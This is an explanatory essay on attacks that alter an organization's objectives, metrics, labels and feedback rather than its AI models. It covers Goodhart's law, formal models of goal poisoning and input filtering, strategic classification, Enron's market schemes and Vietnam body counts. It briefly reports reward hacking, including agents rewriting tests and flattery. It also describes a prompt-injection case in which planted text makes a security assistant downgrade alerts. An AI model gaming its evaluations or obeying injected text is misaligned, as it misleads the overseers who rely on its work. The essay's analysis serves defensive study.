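# Attacks on an Organization's Objectives Rather Than Its AI Models

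## How an organization's goals reach its AI systems, and where they can be altered

An attack on an organization's objectives is an attempt to change what its artificial intelligence (AI) systems work toward while leaving the systems themselves working normally. Hospitals, banks and armies use AI to rank, recommend and act, but none of them can give a machine a goal such as "treat the sickest first" directly. Staff have to translate the goal into forms a computer can process: a number to increase, examples to learn from, written instructions and reports on outcomes. Anyone who can alter that translation can make the organization pursue a goal it did not choose. There may be no break-in to find, and the software keeps running, possibly with better accuracy figures than before.

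An attack on an organization's objectives damages objective coherence, the degree to which what the organization's systems optimize matches its stated goals. (To optimize is to adjust a system until some number is as high or as low as possible.) The term is descriptive and has no settled literature, so the relevant evidence comes from machine learning security, the study of metrics, military history and the theory of deception. Security researchers have begun to describe parts of the problem under other names. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, uses "attacks on intent" for attacks on the gap between an organization's intended purpose and how an AI system carries it out.

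### From a stated goal to a ranked waiting room

The board of a hypothetical hospital with a crowded emergency department declares that the sickest patients should see a doctor first. This is the stated goal, and the board buys an AI system to rank the people in the waiting room. Managers turn the goal into an operational objective, a concrete outcome that the hospital deploys the system to secure. Here, the objective is that no patient with a life-threatening condition waits more than fifteen minutes. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) adds that such an outcome should hold even when someone is attacking the system.

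The hospital's databases don't record whether a patient's condition is life-threatening, so its data team needs a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that can't be measured directly. The team chooses admission to intensive care within 24 hours of arrival because the records already contain it. The system then predicts intensive-care admissions, but hospital staff call the result "urgency."

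Teams have a lot of freedom at this step. A company that wants to lose fewer customers can predict which ones will leave, or it can sort customers into groups without predicting anything. According to *From Business Problems to AI Solutions* (2026), practitioners choose between such options mostly on their own expertise, with little systematic guidance. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) watched a corporate team turn the goal of getting better sales leads into two different prediction problems during one project. They call this process a "negotiated translation."

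In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in healthcare and education about how they made these choices, and found that they largely made do with the data at hand. One wanted to predict complications of diabetes, found heart problems hard to predict, and switched to a measure of kidney function closer to the data already available. Another considered using length of stay to measure how ill someone is, but pointed out that a patient can spend twelve hours in an emergency department because it is crowded or short of staff. The sample is small and came from the researchers' own professional networks, so it shows what such teams do but provides little evidence of how often they do it.

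Next the system needs examples. A machine learning model is a program that gets its behavior from patterns in data instead of from rules a programmer wrote, and it finds those patterns with the help of labels. A label is a human or machine judgment attached to an example, from which the model learns what counts as correct or better. At the hospital, every visit from the past five years gets the label "urgent" or "not urgent," depending on whether the patient went to intensive care, and nurses settle the unclear cases. What a label means depends on how it was produced. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* that a negative label in medical data may mean that nobody tested the patient, not that the patient was well.

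The hospital also uses a language model to write a short summary of each patient for the triage nurse. There is no single correct summary, so the supplier relies on preference data, which are records of which of two outputs a rater preferred. The supplier trains a reward model on these records to score summaries, and then trains the language model to write summaries that score higher. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual arithmetic. The reward model gives each text a score, and the gap between two scores yields the probability that a rater will prefer text A to text B:

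P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible. The reward model is thus also a proxy metric, learned from those choices.

The raters often work for an outside firm. Lambert describes how buyer and vendor agree on long instruction documents, full of corner cases and priorities, before the work begins. Developers also use AI raters for some of this work, though Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. With either kind of rater, a sentence in the rating instructions affects the finished model through thousands of separate judgments. Once deployed, the system receives further instructions in plain language, such as to mention chest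 pain first.

The nurses see the system's behavior as a ranked list with summaries. The hospital learns how well the list works through its feedback channels, which are any routes by which an organization learns what its actions achieved. In this case, they are waiting times, cases where nurses overrule the ranking, and reports of patients who got worse while waiting. Some of this feedback becomes new labels, and some reaches the board as a quarterly chart, which the board uses to revise the goal. If the chart shows many false alarms, for example, the board may ask for fewer urgent flags, and the chain starts again.

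### Goodhart's law

A proxy metric can track a goal well for years, then stop once people or machines start working to raise it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording, which says that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes."

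*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a numerical example that fits the hospital's summary writer. Suppose the model can write three kinds of summary, and the score is 60% true quality and 40% something irrelevant, such as a confident tone.

| Summary | How often the model writes it | True quality | Confident tone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
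| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

For nearly everything the model writes at first, the score reflects quality well, since A is better than B and scores higher. But a model that learns to maximize the score will write C every time, and average quality will fall from about 0.74 to 0.4. Someone who checked the score against ordinary output beforehand would have noticed little, because C appeared only once in fifty summaries.

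That example involved no opponent. Manheim and Garrabrant list three ways a measure can fail without one. Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, extreme values can occur in conditions where the measure's old relationship to the goal no longer holds, and an intervention can break the link between measure and goal. They add adversarial Goodhart, in which another party with different goals exploits the gap between measure and goal. This is close to Campbell's law, under which the more weight decisions place on a social indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it.

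### What an adversary could change

Each link in the hospital's chain offers an adversary something to alter, and each alteration can pass for ordinary business.

| Link | At the hospital | What an adversary could change | What would still look normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | The sickest see a doctor first | The priority itself, by slanting the evidence that reaches the board | A properly minuted decision |
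| Operational objective | Nobody with a life-threatening condition waits over 15 minutes | The definition of "life-threatening" | A signed policy, and a target that the hospital meets |
| Proxy metric | Intensive-care admission within 24 hours | The choice of measure, for instance a switch to length of stay | A routine technical revision, perhaps with better accuracy |
| Labels and instructions | Past visits marked urgent or not; guidance for raters | The marks on one kind of patient, or one line of the guidance | Training that finishes without errors |
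| System behavior | The ranked list and summaries | The text and data that the system reads about a patient | Intact servers, passwords and model files |
| Feedback | Waiting times, overrules, reports of harm | Which missed cases get a report | A quiet dashboard |
| Revised goal | Next quarter's priorities | Nothing more; the board makes the change itself | A sensible response to the figures |

High accuracy is weak evidence that a model's labels are sound. A data team usually tests a model on held-out labels that came from the same process as the training labels. If a contractor has consistently and wrongly marked a certain kind of patient "not urgent", a model that repeats the mistake will pass the test. Adebamowo and colleagues make the same point about honest errors, noting that a model can be accurate, reproducible and formally fair but still rest on the wrong representation of the patients.

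The interviews by Guerdan and colleagues suggest why a hostile change of metric could go unnoticed. Several interviewees held predictive performance to a fixed cutoff (one used 0.7 on a common scale where 0.5 is chance) but were flexible about whether the target captured what they cared about. If an adversary proposed a target that was easier to predict, such a team would see an improvement on the one criterion it treated as strict. Small edits to labels could also go unnoticed. One data scientist, working on animal diseases, revised the label definitions with a vet 20 to 30 times and accepted that about 10% of diseases would carry the wrong label. That tolerance is reasonable for scattered mistakes but much less safe if all the mistakes concern the same kind of patient, and a simple error count will not distinguish the two cases.

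A hospital that buys a ready-made model to write its summaries can check even less. Lambert notes that outsiders cannot really check whether a commercial model behaves as the instructions to its raters specified, because the companies keep that work private.

The table's last row also shows a weakness in the definition of objective coherence, which compares what systems optimize with the goals an organization has stated. If forged feedback reports persuade the hospital's board to state a different goal, and the staff then adjust the ranking to match, coherence is high again. A fair assessment therefore has to examine how the organization arrived at its stated goals, as well as whether its AI systems follow them.

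### Bad metrics, misbehaving models and hostile interference

Patients can wait too long for care even without an attacker. In the best-known real case, a program selected patients for extra care. Adebamowo and colleagues recount that Obermeyer and colleagues found it used future healthcare costs as a proxy for illness. Hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower need scores. Nobody had tampered with anything, and a conventional check would have approved cost as a measure because it was convenient and well measured. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Obermeyer and colleagues cautioned that they had studied one algorithm at one academic medical center, and they later developed a fairer and more accurate version.

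A model can also cause the trouble by itself. In reward hacking, training pushes a model toward outputs that score well while their real quality declines. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys examples ranging from padded answers and flattery to programming agents that rewrite the tests they have to pass. It traces them to the same compression that the hospital's data team performed, in which a single score has to stand for many qualities. Very different behaviors can then earn the same score; a flawed scorer might rate a valid proof and a fabricated one equally. The survey finds versions of this gap between score and quality whether the score comes from human raters, AI raters or automatic checks.

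Hostile interference requires another party with aims of its own. Allahbakhsh and colleagues count a wrong answer as a successful attack only if a specified adversary could feasibly have induced it and it defeats an operational objective. Patients wait too long in all of these cases, so the distinction is hard to apply from results alone, but it affects what a repair can achieve. Replacing cost with a better measure of need removes that particular error from a hospital's system, whereas an opponent will look for a way around the new measure.

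An opponent may also leave the chain untouched and exploit a fault that already exists. For example, a private clinic might discover that certain phrases in a referral letter move a patient up the hospital's waiting list. If it adds them to every letter, its patients see a doctor sooner and sicker people wait longer. This is a simple form of adversarial Goodhart, in which the clinic exploits an unintentional fault without altering any label or instruction.

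### How this differs from an attack on a model

Much of the research on AI security deals with attacks on the model. An attacker may alter an input, for example by changing an image slightly so that a classifier misreads it, or steal the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A user may "jailbreak" a chatbot by finding wording that gets it to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In all of these cases the organization's idea of success is still correct, and better protection of the model helps. If a hospital has labeled the wrong patients as urgent, protecting the model does not fix the error, and a more capable model would learn the wrong ranking more thoroughly.

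Both kinds of attack affect a system's behavior. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes attackers' aims as widening from network access and data theft to manipulating what AI systems do. Allahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish three layers, which are resources, behavior and objectives. Resources are components such as servers, passwords, data stores and model files. Behavior is what the learned models produce with those resources, such as rankings, summaries and actions. Objectives are the outcomes the organization wants from that behavior. A conventional penetration test, in which hired testers try to break into a system, mainly looks for ways to compromise resources. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want testers to also check whether an adversary can make the behavior defeat the objective.

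Their running example is an assistant in a security operations center, the office where an organization's analysts watch for intrusions. The assistant summarizes alerts, looks up information about threats, recommends how serious each alert is and can start prepared responses, though destructive actions need a person's approval. Its operational objective is that no serious incident gets downgraded or closed without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation. The adversary is an outsider with no password and no access to the model, but some of the material the assistant reads, such as web pages and log entries, contains text that outsiders wrote. If the assistant treats a planted sentence as an instruction rather than as evidence, it may downgrade a serious alert that no analyst then looks at in time, so the objective fails even though the resources are intact.

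This example is an illustration. Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe how a tester would run the scenario, with a clean run for comparison and repeated trials, but they report no results, so the example does not show how often such an attack would work against a real assistant. It is also only partly an attack on objectives, because it uses what security researchers call "prompt injection," which means planting instructions in text that a model reads. A model that separated instructions from evidence more reliably would resist it.

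In Dykstra's example of an attack on intent, the weakness is further from the model, in the organization's instruction. An organization tells its cyber-defense agent to "reduce alert volume," and the agent suppresses noisy signals that happen to be important. An intruder whose activity resembles that noise benefits without planting anything. A better model might carry out the same instruction more efficiently.

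Other cases fall on both sides. Corrupted labels change the target and, through training, the weights. Someone with a stolen password may edit only the rating instructions. Allahbakhsh and colleagues warn that the boundary between resources and behavior "should not be overstated," since controlling the resources remains a powerful way to control the behavior.

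## How an opponent exploits a metric: the formal models

Goodhart's law is a loose generalization, but several researchers have formalized it in models precise enough to calculate with. In these models, G is an outcome's value for the organization's real goal, and M is its score on the proxy metric. In Manheim and Garrabrant's version, the organization accepts every outcome whose M reaches some cutoff c, and raising c makes the selection stricter.

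### Four ways for a metric and a goal to part

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error:

M = G + normal(μ, σ²)

Here normal(μ, σ²) is a random error with average μ and variance σ², a measure of its spread. If the true value and the error both average zero and have the same variance, an outcome that scores 4 has a true value of 2 on average. Selection still helps, but the gain in true value is smaller than the gain in score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect the most fundamental of the four and write that "it cannot be avoided."

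In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between metric and goal changes at high scores:

G = M + x if M ≤ a, but G = M + y if M > a

The change happens at the score a, and x and y are the errors on either side of it. For example, some wind gauges read too low when the wind exceeds their design limit, so an engineer who learned in ordinary weather how readings relate to damage will underestimate the damage from a storm.

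Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. Scores on two school tests may be correlated partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher drills everyone in test-taking, that shared cause changes, and one score will probably predict the other less well. If the teacher rewrites the grades instead, the link between grades and learning breaks completely.

Adversarial Goodhart can work through any of these three effects. Sometimes the organization creates the other party's motive by paying for the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

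### Goal poisoning, with numbers

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, expanded the adversarial case into a set of toy models with a victim V and an opponent O. One of them, goal poisoning, has four parts:

- G_V = x
- M_V = X, where X is drawn from normal(x, σ²(y))
- G_O = −x
- M_O = (X, y)

The victim wants a high true value x but sees only X, a noisy score centered on x. The noise grows with a second feature, y. The opponent wants x to be low and sees both X and y, so it can steer the victim toward options with a large y, where a high score is weak evidence of a high value.

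Suppose the victim has 100 honest options and picks the one with the highest score. Each option has a true value of 1, and its score has noise with a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of 0.1. The opponent adds decoys with a true value of 0 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The opponent has a little more power here than in Manheim's formulas, because it can create options as well as select among them.

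The highest of 100 normal draws is usually about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the best honest option scores about 1 + 2.5 × 0.1 = 1.25. A single decoy beats 1.25 with a probability of 10.6%, so the chance that none of n decoys beats it is 0.894^n. For ten decoys that is 0.33, so the victim picks a decoy about two times in three. For 100 decoys it is roughly 0.00001, so the victim almost always picks one. The best honest score varies a little around 1.25, which changes these results by well under a percentage point. With ten decoys, the average true value of the victim's choice falls from 1 to 0.33, even though the winning scores go up.

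Selecting harder makes this worse. The table shows how many of the 100 honest options and ten decoys pass a given cutoff on average.

| Cutoff c | Honest options that pass | Decoys that pass | Decoys as a share of those passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 1.0 | 50 | 1.6 | 3% |
| 1.1 | 16 | 1.4 | 8% |
| 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 34% |
| 1.3 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 88% |
| 1.5 | 0.00003 | 0.67 | Over 99.9% |

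A moderate cutoff works well because it removes most of the decoys. A cutoff above 1.1 removes the honest options, whose scores all lie close to 1, but leaves some decoys, whose scores are more widely spread. An organization that tested its metric with a moderate cutoff would therefore conclude that the metric filters out bad options. Searching more options has a similar effect to raising the cutoff. If one option in eleven is a decoy, a victim that looks at 11 options picks a decoy about 12% of the time, but one that looks at 1,100 does so more than 99.9% of the time.

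*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for "best-of-N" selection, in which an AI system generates N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the score's errors are normally distributed and largest for answers of true value r. As N grows, the true value of the chosen answer tends toward r. If r is below the average true value, best-of-N with a large enough N does worse than picking an answer at random. In the decoy example, r is 0 and the average is 0.91.

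The result depends on the link between noise and low value. Gui and colleagues show that if normal errors are the same size for every answer, a larger N keeps helping. If very large errors are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), the benefit eventually disappears and the chosen answer is no better than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a worse example, in which large errors go together with low true values and optimizing the metric drives the goal to its minimum. An opponent creates this pattern with decoys, though the paper leaves malicious players to future work.

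Gui and colleagues examined 65 pairings of a reward model with a task, with no opponent involved. In six of them, all on code-generation tasks, answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average. This suggests that a victim's metric usually isn't that badly broken to begin with, and that an opponent would have to work to break it.

The opponent can gain even if the decoys have some value. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) models two groups of job candidates with the same spread of true quality but different amounts of noise in their assessments. An employer that hires fewer than half of the candidates by score alone takes too many from the noisier group. An employer that knew how noisy each group's scores were could correct for this. Goal poisoning likewise depends on the victim ignoring y, and on the opponent finding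 options that are noisy enough. If the decoys' noise were 0.3 instead of 1, even 100 of them would win only about 0.2% of the time.

### Optimization theft

An opponent can also use the victim's selection for its own purposes without offering it anything worse. Manheim calls this "adversarial optimization theft":

M_V = G_V + X and M_O = G_O · X

The victim's metric includes an irrelevant term, X, and the opponent knows this. Before the victim chooses, the opponent favors cases where G_O × X is high.

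A hypothetical foundation scores grant applications on quality and, by accident, on length. An opponent wants the money to go to the north of the country. It can't change the scoring, but it runs the workshop where applicants get writing advice, and it encourages long applications from the north and short ones from the south. X is +1 for a long application and −1 for a short one, and G_O is +1 for the north and −1 for the south, so the product of X and G_O is +1 for both types that the workshop encourages. Half of the applications are still long and half still come from the north, so checking those totals won't reveal a change. But the foundation's metric favors long applications, and those now come from the north.

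Manheim states that, for any normally distributed X, G_O and M_O are uncorrelated until the victim selects. If G_O and X are independent, this holds only when X has mean zero, as it does here. Average quality doesn't fall in this example either, so a review of the funded projects' quality would not reveal that the foundation has lost control over where its money goes.

Manheim's real-world case for this kind of planning around a known optimizer is Enron's manipulation of electricity prices.

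### False data, missing data and rewritten rewards

In the next group of models, the opponent manipulates what the victim learns. The victim receives public data D(x_i | t), meaning events x_i that describe the world at time t, and builds a model to choose actions that bring a reward f(x | t). In input spoofing, the opponent generates some of the events. For example, traders can post orders they mean to cancel so that other traders' systems detect demand that doesn't exist. In a variant, the victim chooses its own data sources, and the opponent builds one that looks especially informative.

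In input filtering, the opponent hides some events from the victim, but every event the victim does see is real. Filtering can require tampering with far fewer reports than spoofing. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 case reports describe harm. If the opponent suppresses 50 of those, the apparent rate of harm drops from 10% to 5.3% (50 out of 950). To get the same rate by spoofing, the opponent would have to add 900 false reports of harmless cases (100 out of 1,900). Checking that each report is authentic would catch the false reports but not the suppression.

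Manheim's last group, goal co-option, covers opponents with access to the system that the victim runs on or relies on. They can replace the reward function instead of exploiting an imperfect metric, intercept the victim's outputs, or change stored labels and data. Changing even a limited number of training labels can do serious damage.

### When people adapt to a published rule

Most people who game a metric want something for themselves and have no wish to harm the organization. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this as a game between a Jury (the organization) and a Contestant (the people it judges). Jury moves first and publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each person on the basis of features x. Contestant then changes x into Δ(x), at a cost of c(x, Δ(x)). The payoffs are:

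- Jury: the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x)
- Contestant: the average of f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))

The correct verdict is h(x), which depends on a person's original features, so Jury wants to judge people as they were before they adapted. Contestant gains 2 when a person moves from rejection (−1) to acceptance (+1), so a person adapts only if doing so costs less than 2.

Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that uses the number of books in a household to predict a pupil's success. Suppose the school wants pupils from homes with more than 50 books, each extra book costs 0.1, and a family will spend anything less than 2 to get in. If the school admits everyone with at least 51 books, any family that starts with 32 or more will get in, buying books if necessary. If the cutoff is 70, a family with 51 books will buy 19 more for 1.9, but a family with 50 won't buy the 20 it needs, because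 they cost 2. The school then admits exactly the pupils it wants, but qualified families with fewer than 70 books have to buy more.

The main result extends this trick to a broad class of costs, which Hardt and colleagues call separable:

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

The cost of moving from x to y is c₂(y) − c₁(x), or zero if that difference is negative. With such costs, Jury can replace any rule with a cutoff on c₂ and do equally well, so it only has to learn the best cutoff from labeled examples. Given enough examples, an efficient algorithm will very probably come within any chosen margin of the best accuracy possible against gaming. That accuracy may still be poor if unqualified people can adapt at as little cost as qualified ones. For arbitrary cost functions, even closely approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in all cases unless P = NP.

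Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on review spam from a Brazilian social network, using an estimate of how hard it would be for spammers to change their messages. The method beat a standard classifier even when the estimate was substantially wrong and there was only a little gaming.

The theorem assumes that Jury knows the costs, that people see the rule and respond perfectly, and that adapting never changes whether someone deserves acceptance. Later work relaxes each assumption. In *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026), a firm knows the costs exactly at first but later knows only a range of possible costs. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), people can become better qualified by adapting, as a student does by studying harder.

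*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that keeping the rule secret also makes it harder for the organization to predict how people will respond. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study people who can't see the current rule and adapt to a weighted average of past ones. The organization's worst-case number of mistakes can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how long people remember old rules. At γ = 0.9, that is a factor of ten. These worst-case bounds apply to learning methods that use no randomness, so they show that secrecy can lead to more mistakes, but not that it usually does.

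Adaptation can also make a rule impossible to learn. In *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) construct a set of rules that each accept a few isolated points on a line. No two rules share a point, so one accepted example identifies the right rule. Once people can move a short distance, each rule in effect accepts everyone near its points, and the rules overlap so much that no fixed number of examples guarantees a good choice among them. The construction is artificial. Filmus and colleagues also prove that learning remains possible when ordinary arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms and comparisons can describe both the rules and the possible moves, which covers most rules an organization would use.

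### What the opponent must know and control

| Model | What the opponent must know | What it must control |
|---|---|---|
| Goal poisoning | The victim's metric, and which options have noisy scores | Some of the options the victim considers |
| Optimization theft | The victim's metric, including its irrelevant part | An earlier choice that ties the irrelevant part to the opponent's goal |
| Input spoofing | Which data the victim learns from | A source of that data |
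| Input filtering | Which true events would work against it | Whether those events reach the victim |
| Goal co-option | Where the rewards, labels or outputs are, and what a change would do | The system that holds them |
| Strategic classification | The published rule and its own costs | Its own features |

Attackers with less access generally need more knowledge. An outsider who can change only their own features has to understand the rule well, whereas someone who can edit the reward function needs much less insight into the victim's metric. But outsiders can often acquire this knowledge. Hardt and colleagues note that people can often infer a secret rule from its decisions, and Manheim cites research on copying a model to find its weaknesses.

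### Whether these failures are unavoidable

Manheim describes the failures as "in some senses unavoidable." Any model of a complex system is simpler than the system, and the victim also has to model other agents, so its model will always be wrong in some situations. Yet Manheim also concludes in the same paper that the failures are "mitigable or avoidable if anticipated." The two statements are compatible if the first means that some errors will always exist and the second means that particular ways of exploiting them can be mitigated or avoided. But even if some error always exists, we can't infer from this how much damage an opponent can do with it.

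Wang and Huang (2026) give a more exact argument in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. An AI agent divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation measures only some of them. The agent gives weight λ to the evaluation and weight 1 − λ to what the designer truly values. If the designer values an unmeasured quality at w, the agent acts as if it were worth only (1 − λ)w, so it puts too little effort there. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug."

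The loss can be small, however. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, only one is measured, λ = 0.5, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluation gives the measured quality its proper weight, effort on the unmeasured one falls from 50% to 20% of the total, but the overall value of the work falls by only about 5%. The proof also assumes that effort on one quality does nothing for another. An agent that can raise its measured accuracy only by checking its sources will also improve the reliability of its sources, even if no one measures it.

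Another line of theory concerns whether a proxy can ever be safe. Skalse and colleagues (2022) called a proxy "hackable" if it ranks some pair of courses of action in the opposite order from the true goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) also derives their impossibility result, from a more general theory. If an agent can adjust its behavior continuously in every direction, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks everything exactly as the goal does or scores everything the same, which makes it useless. If the set of possible behaviors is finite, however, a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true goal always exists, except in a degenerate case that the 2026 paper identifies and excludes. Restricting what a system may do can thus remove the problem in principle, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find such a proxy, and an opponent that can add behaviors to the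 set may undo the guarantee.

Experiments on best-of-N selection also count against the strongest version of the claim. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each score removed the rise and fall in accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports only modest gains for robot-control models from choosing at random among high-scoring options. Neither experiment included an opponent who could adapt to the fix.

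An organization that tests on a small scale and then searches on a large one could miss a defect entirely. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of scores can change the average result by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N of the full range of values, where N is the number of answers the system chooses among. For a defect in the top 0.1%, that limit is about 1% when N is 10 and 63% when N is 1,000. An inexact metric always leaves some gap between metric and goal, but whether an opponent can reach that gap, and how difficult it is to do so, depends on the organization's choices.

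### Where the toy models fall short

Manheim calls the models deliberately simplified and excludes some cases, including coordinated groups of agents and systems whose own outputs later serve as evidence that they work. The decoy calculation simplifies further by assuming that decoys cost nothing, that nobody investigates them, and that the victim chooses only once. A real purchasing department that bought a worthless product would probably notice, and it might blacklist the supplier. After a few such purchases, it would also have learned that some kinds of supplier have unreliable scores, and goal poisoning works only while the victim ignores this unreliability. The calculation therefore fits best when the victim discovers the true value of its choice late or never, as when an analyst wrongly closes a security alert.

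The only cost in strategic classification is the cost of adapting. The models leave out fines and prosecutions, and they require the organization to accept or reject everyone immediately. Real organizations can delay a decision and ask for more evidence. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) adds the option of declining to decide, and finds that using it optimally never increases the organization's losses and can deter manipulation if adapting is costly enough.

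The opponents in these models also have unrealistically simple goals. In goal poisoning, O wants the exact opposite of what V wants, but Hardt and colleagues point out that both sides often gain from a correct decision, as when a good student gets into a good college. An intruder may care only that one alert among thousands is closed, in which case average performance would barely change.

Perhaps the largest omission in these models is the people who choose the metric. The victim has a single known goal and a single metric, and no model has a variable for those people. A hospital's board, managers and data team may each define "urgent" differently, and they revise the metric through meetings and memos. An opponent who influences those discussions doesn't need to exploit a flaw in the current metric.

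## Manipulating the numbers an organization steers by

### Enron and California's electricity market

Manheim's example of an opponent that planned around a known optimizer is Enron, an energy company that traded electricity and natural gas. In 1998, California opened a wholesale electricity market that was meant to deliver reliable power at a competitive price. The state's Power Exchange ran an auction for power, and its Independent System Operator (ISO) ran the grid and bought last-minute power as needed to keep supply equal to demand. The ISO couldn't observe what traders intended to deliver the next day, so it relied on the schedules they submitted.

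Several of Enron's schemes used false schedules. As Energy Risk's *Enron's California schemes haunt regulators 15 years later* explains, "Fat Boy" exploited a rule that each schedule's planned supply had to equal its planned demand. A trader with 700 megawatts of power but customers for only 500 could satisfy the rule by claiming 700 megawatts of demand. When 200 megawatts of that demand failed to appear, the surplus power was already on the grid, and the ISO paid the last-minute price for it. "Ricochet" paired exports scheduled a day ahead with last-minute imports, so that Californian power seemed to come from elsewhere. "Death Star" collected payments for relieving congestion on power lines without relieving any.

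Other companies moved the price of natural gas, which fed into the price of electricity. Trade publications compiled gas price indices from what traders told them. Staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees US wholesale energy markets, investigated and called false reporting "epidemic" in their *Final Report on Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003). Five major trading companies, none of them Enron, admitted that employees had invented trades, left out real ones, or changed prices and volumes. Some traders believed the publications could tell the fictional trades from the real ones, but FERC's staff couldn't confirm this.

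Reliant, a power company, pushed up gas prices with real trades. In quick bursts, it bought and sold many times the gas it needed at Topock, a delivery point on California's border, selling near the top of the price rise it had caused. FERC's staff calculated that without this trading, gas there would have cost about $8.54 less per million British thermal units in December 2000, and about $1.69 less over nine months. The practice did not violate the certificate under which Reliant sold gas, because the regulations did not explicitly prohibit it.

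The manipulation's cost to California is hard to estimate. The staff concluded that a shortage of supply and "a fatally flawed market design" were the root causes of the crisis, and that both made manipulation much easier. They could not tell how much of the high gas price came from real scarcity. Some of the damage outlasted the false numbers, because buyers who signed long-term contracts during the crisis treated current prices as a guide to future ones. The staff estimated that if current power prices were three times above a fair level, the price of a two-year contract should come down by about a third.

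FERC ordered the investigation in February 2002 and in May released internal memos describing Enron's schemes. Many of the schemes violated anti-gaming provisions that had been in the market's rules since 1998, so a general ban on gaming had not been enough to prevent them. The staff recommended that offenders give up their profits. According to FERC (2020), its litigation staff later recommended that Enron forfeit more than $1.6 billion. That was Enron's entire profit in the Western states from 1997 through 2003, so it does not measure how much Californians lost.

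This was hostile manipulation, even though Enron wanted money and had no particular wish to harm California. Enron knowingly gave false information to an organization whose response it could predict.

### Counting the dead in Vietnam

In the Vietnam War, most of the distortion was self-inflicted. Allied commanders in Normandy in 1944 could judge progress by the ground they had taken, but Vietnam had no clear front lines (Daddis, 2009, *No Sure Victory*). In February 1966, Washington gave General William Westmoreland, who led the US Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), several goals, including inflicting losses on communist forces as fast as they could field new men. The best-known proxy metric for this goal was the body count, the number of enemy dead that troops found on the battlefield.

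Moïse's *The War in Numbers* describes how MACV estimated total enemy losses from body counts. For every 100 known dead, it added 28 (35 by 1967) to allow for men who would die of their wounds later or be permanently disabled. A unit that invented 100 bodies in 1967 could therefore add 135 to the official figure. Low counts hurt an officer's chances of promotion, and exaggeration was common. Some officers counted dead civilians as enemy troops, and others made numbers up. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded US forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, recalled superiors telling him to invent a figure when he didn't have one.

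Many Army generals distrusted the body count. Douglas Kinnard, a scholar and former general, sent a 60-item survey to 173 generals who had held commands in Vietnam, according to War Room, a publication of the US Army War College. History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* reports that nearly two-thirds of the generals called the count "often inflated." One general said he shuddered to think how many American soldiers had died on missions to count bodies.

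Surprisingly, the overall total may have been about right. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, estimates that it was off by no more than 15 or 20%. Moïse also doubts that total losses were seriously exaggerated, but for a different reason. Askonas writes that the largest share of the count came from artillery and bombing, where assessments were more careful. Moïse writes that troops could seldom inspect the targets of such attacks, and that the deaths nobody could count at least roughly balanced the ones officers invented. If Moïse is correct, the total was accurate by luck, and the count would still have been a poor guide to which units were doing well, because the errors wouldn't have canceled out within each battalion.

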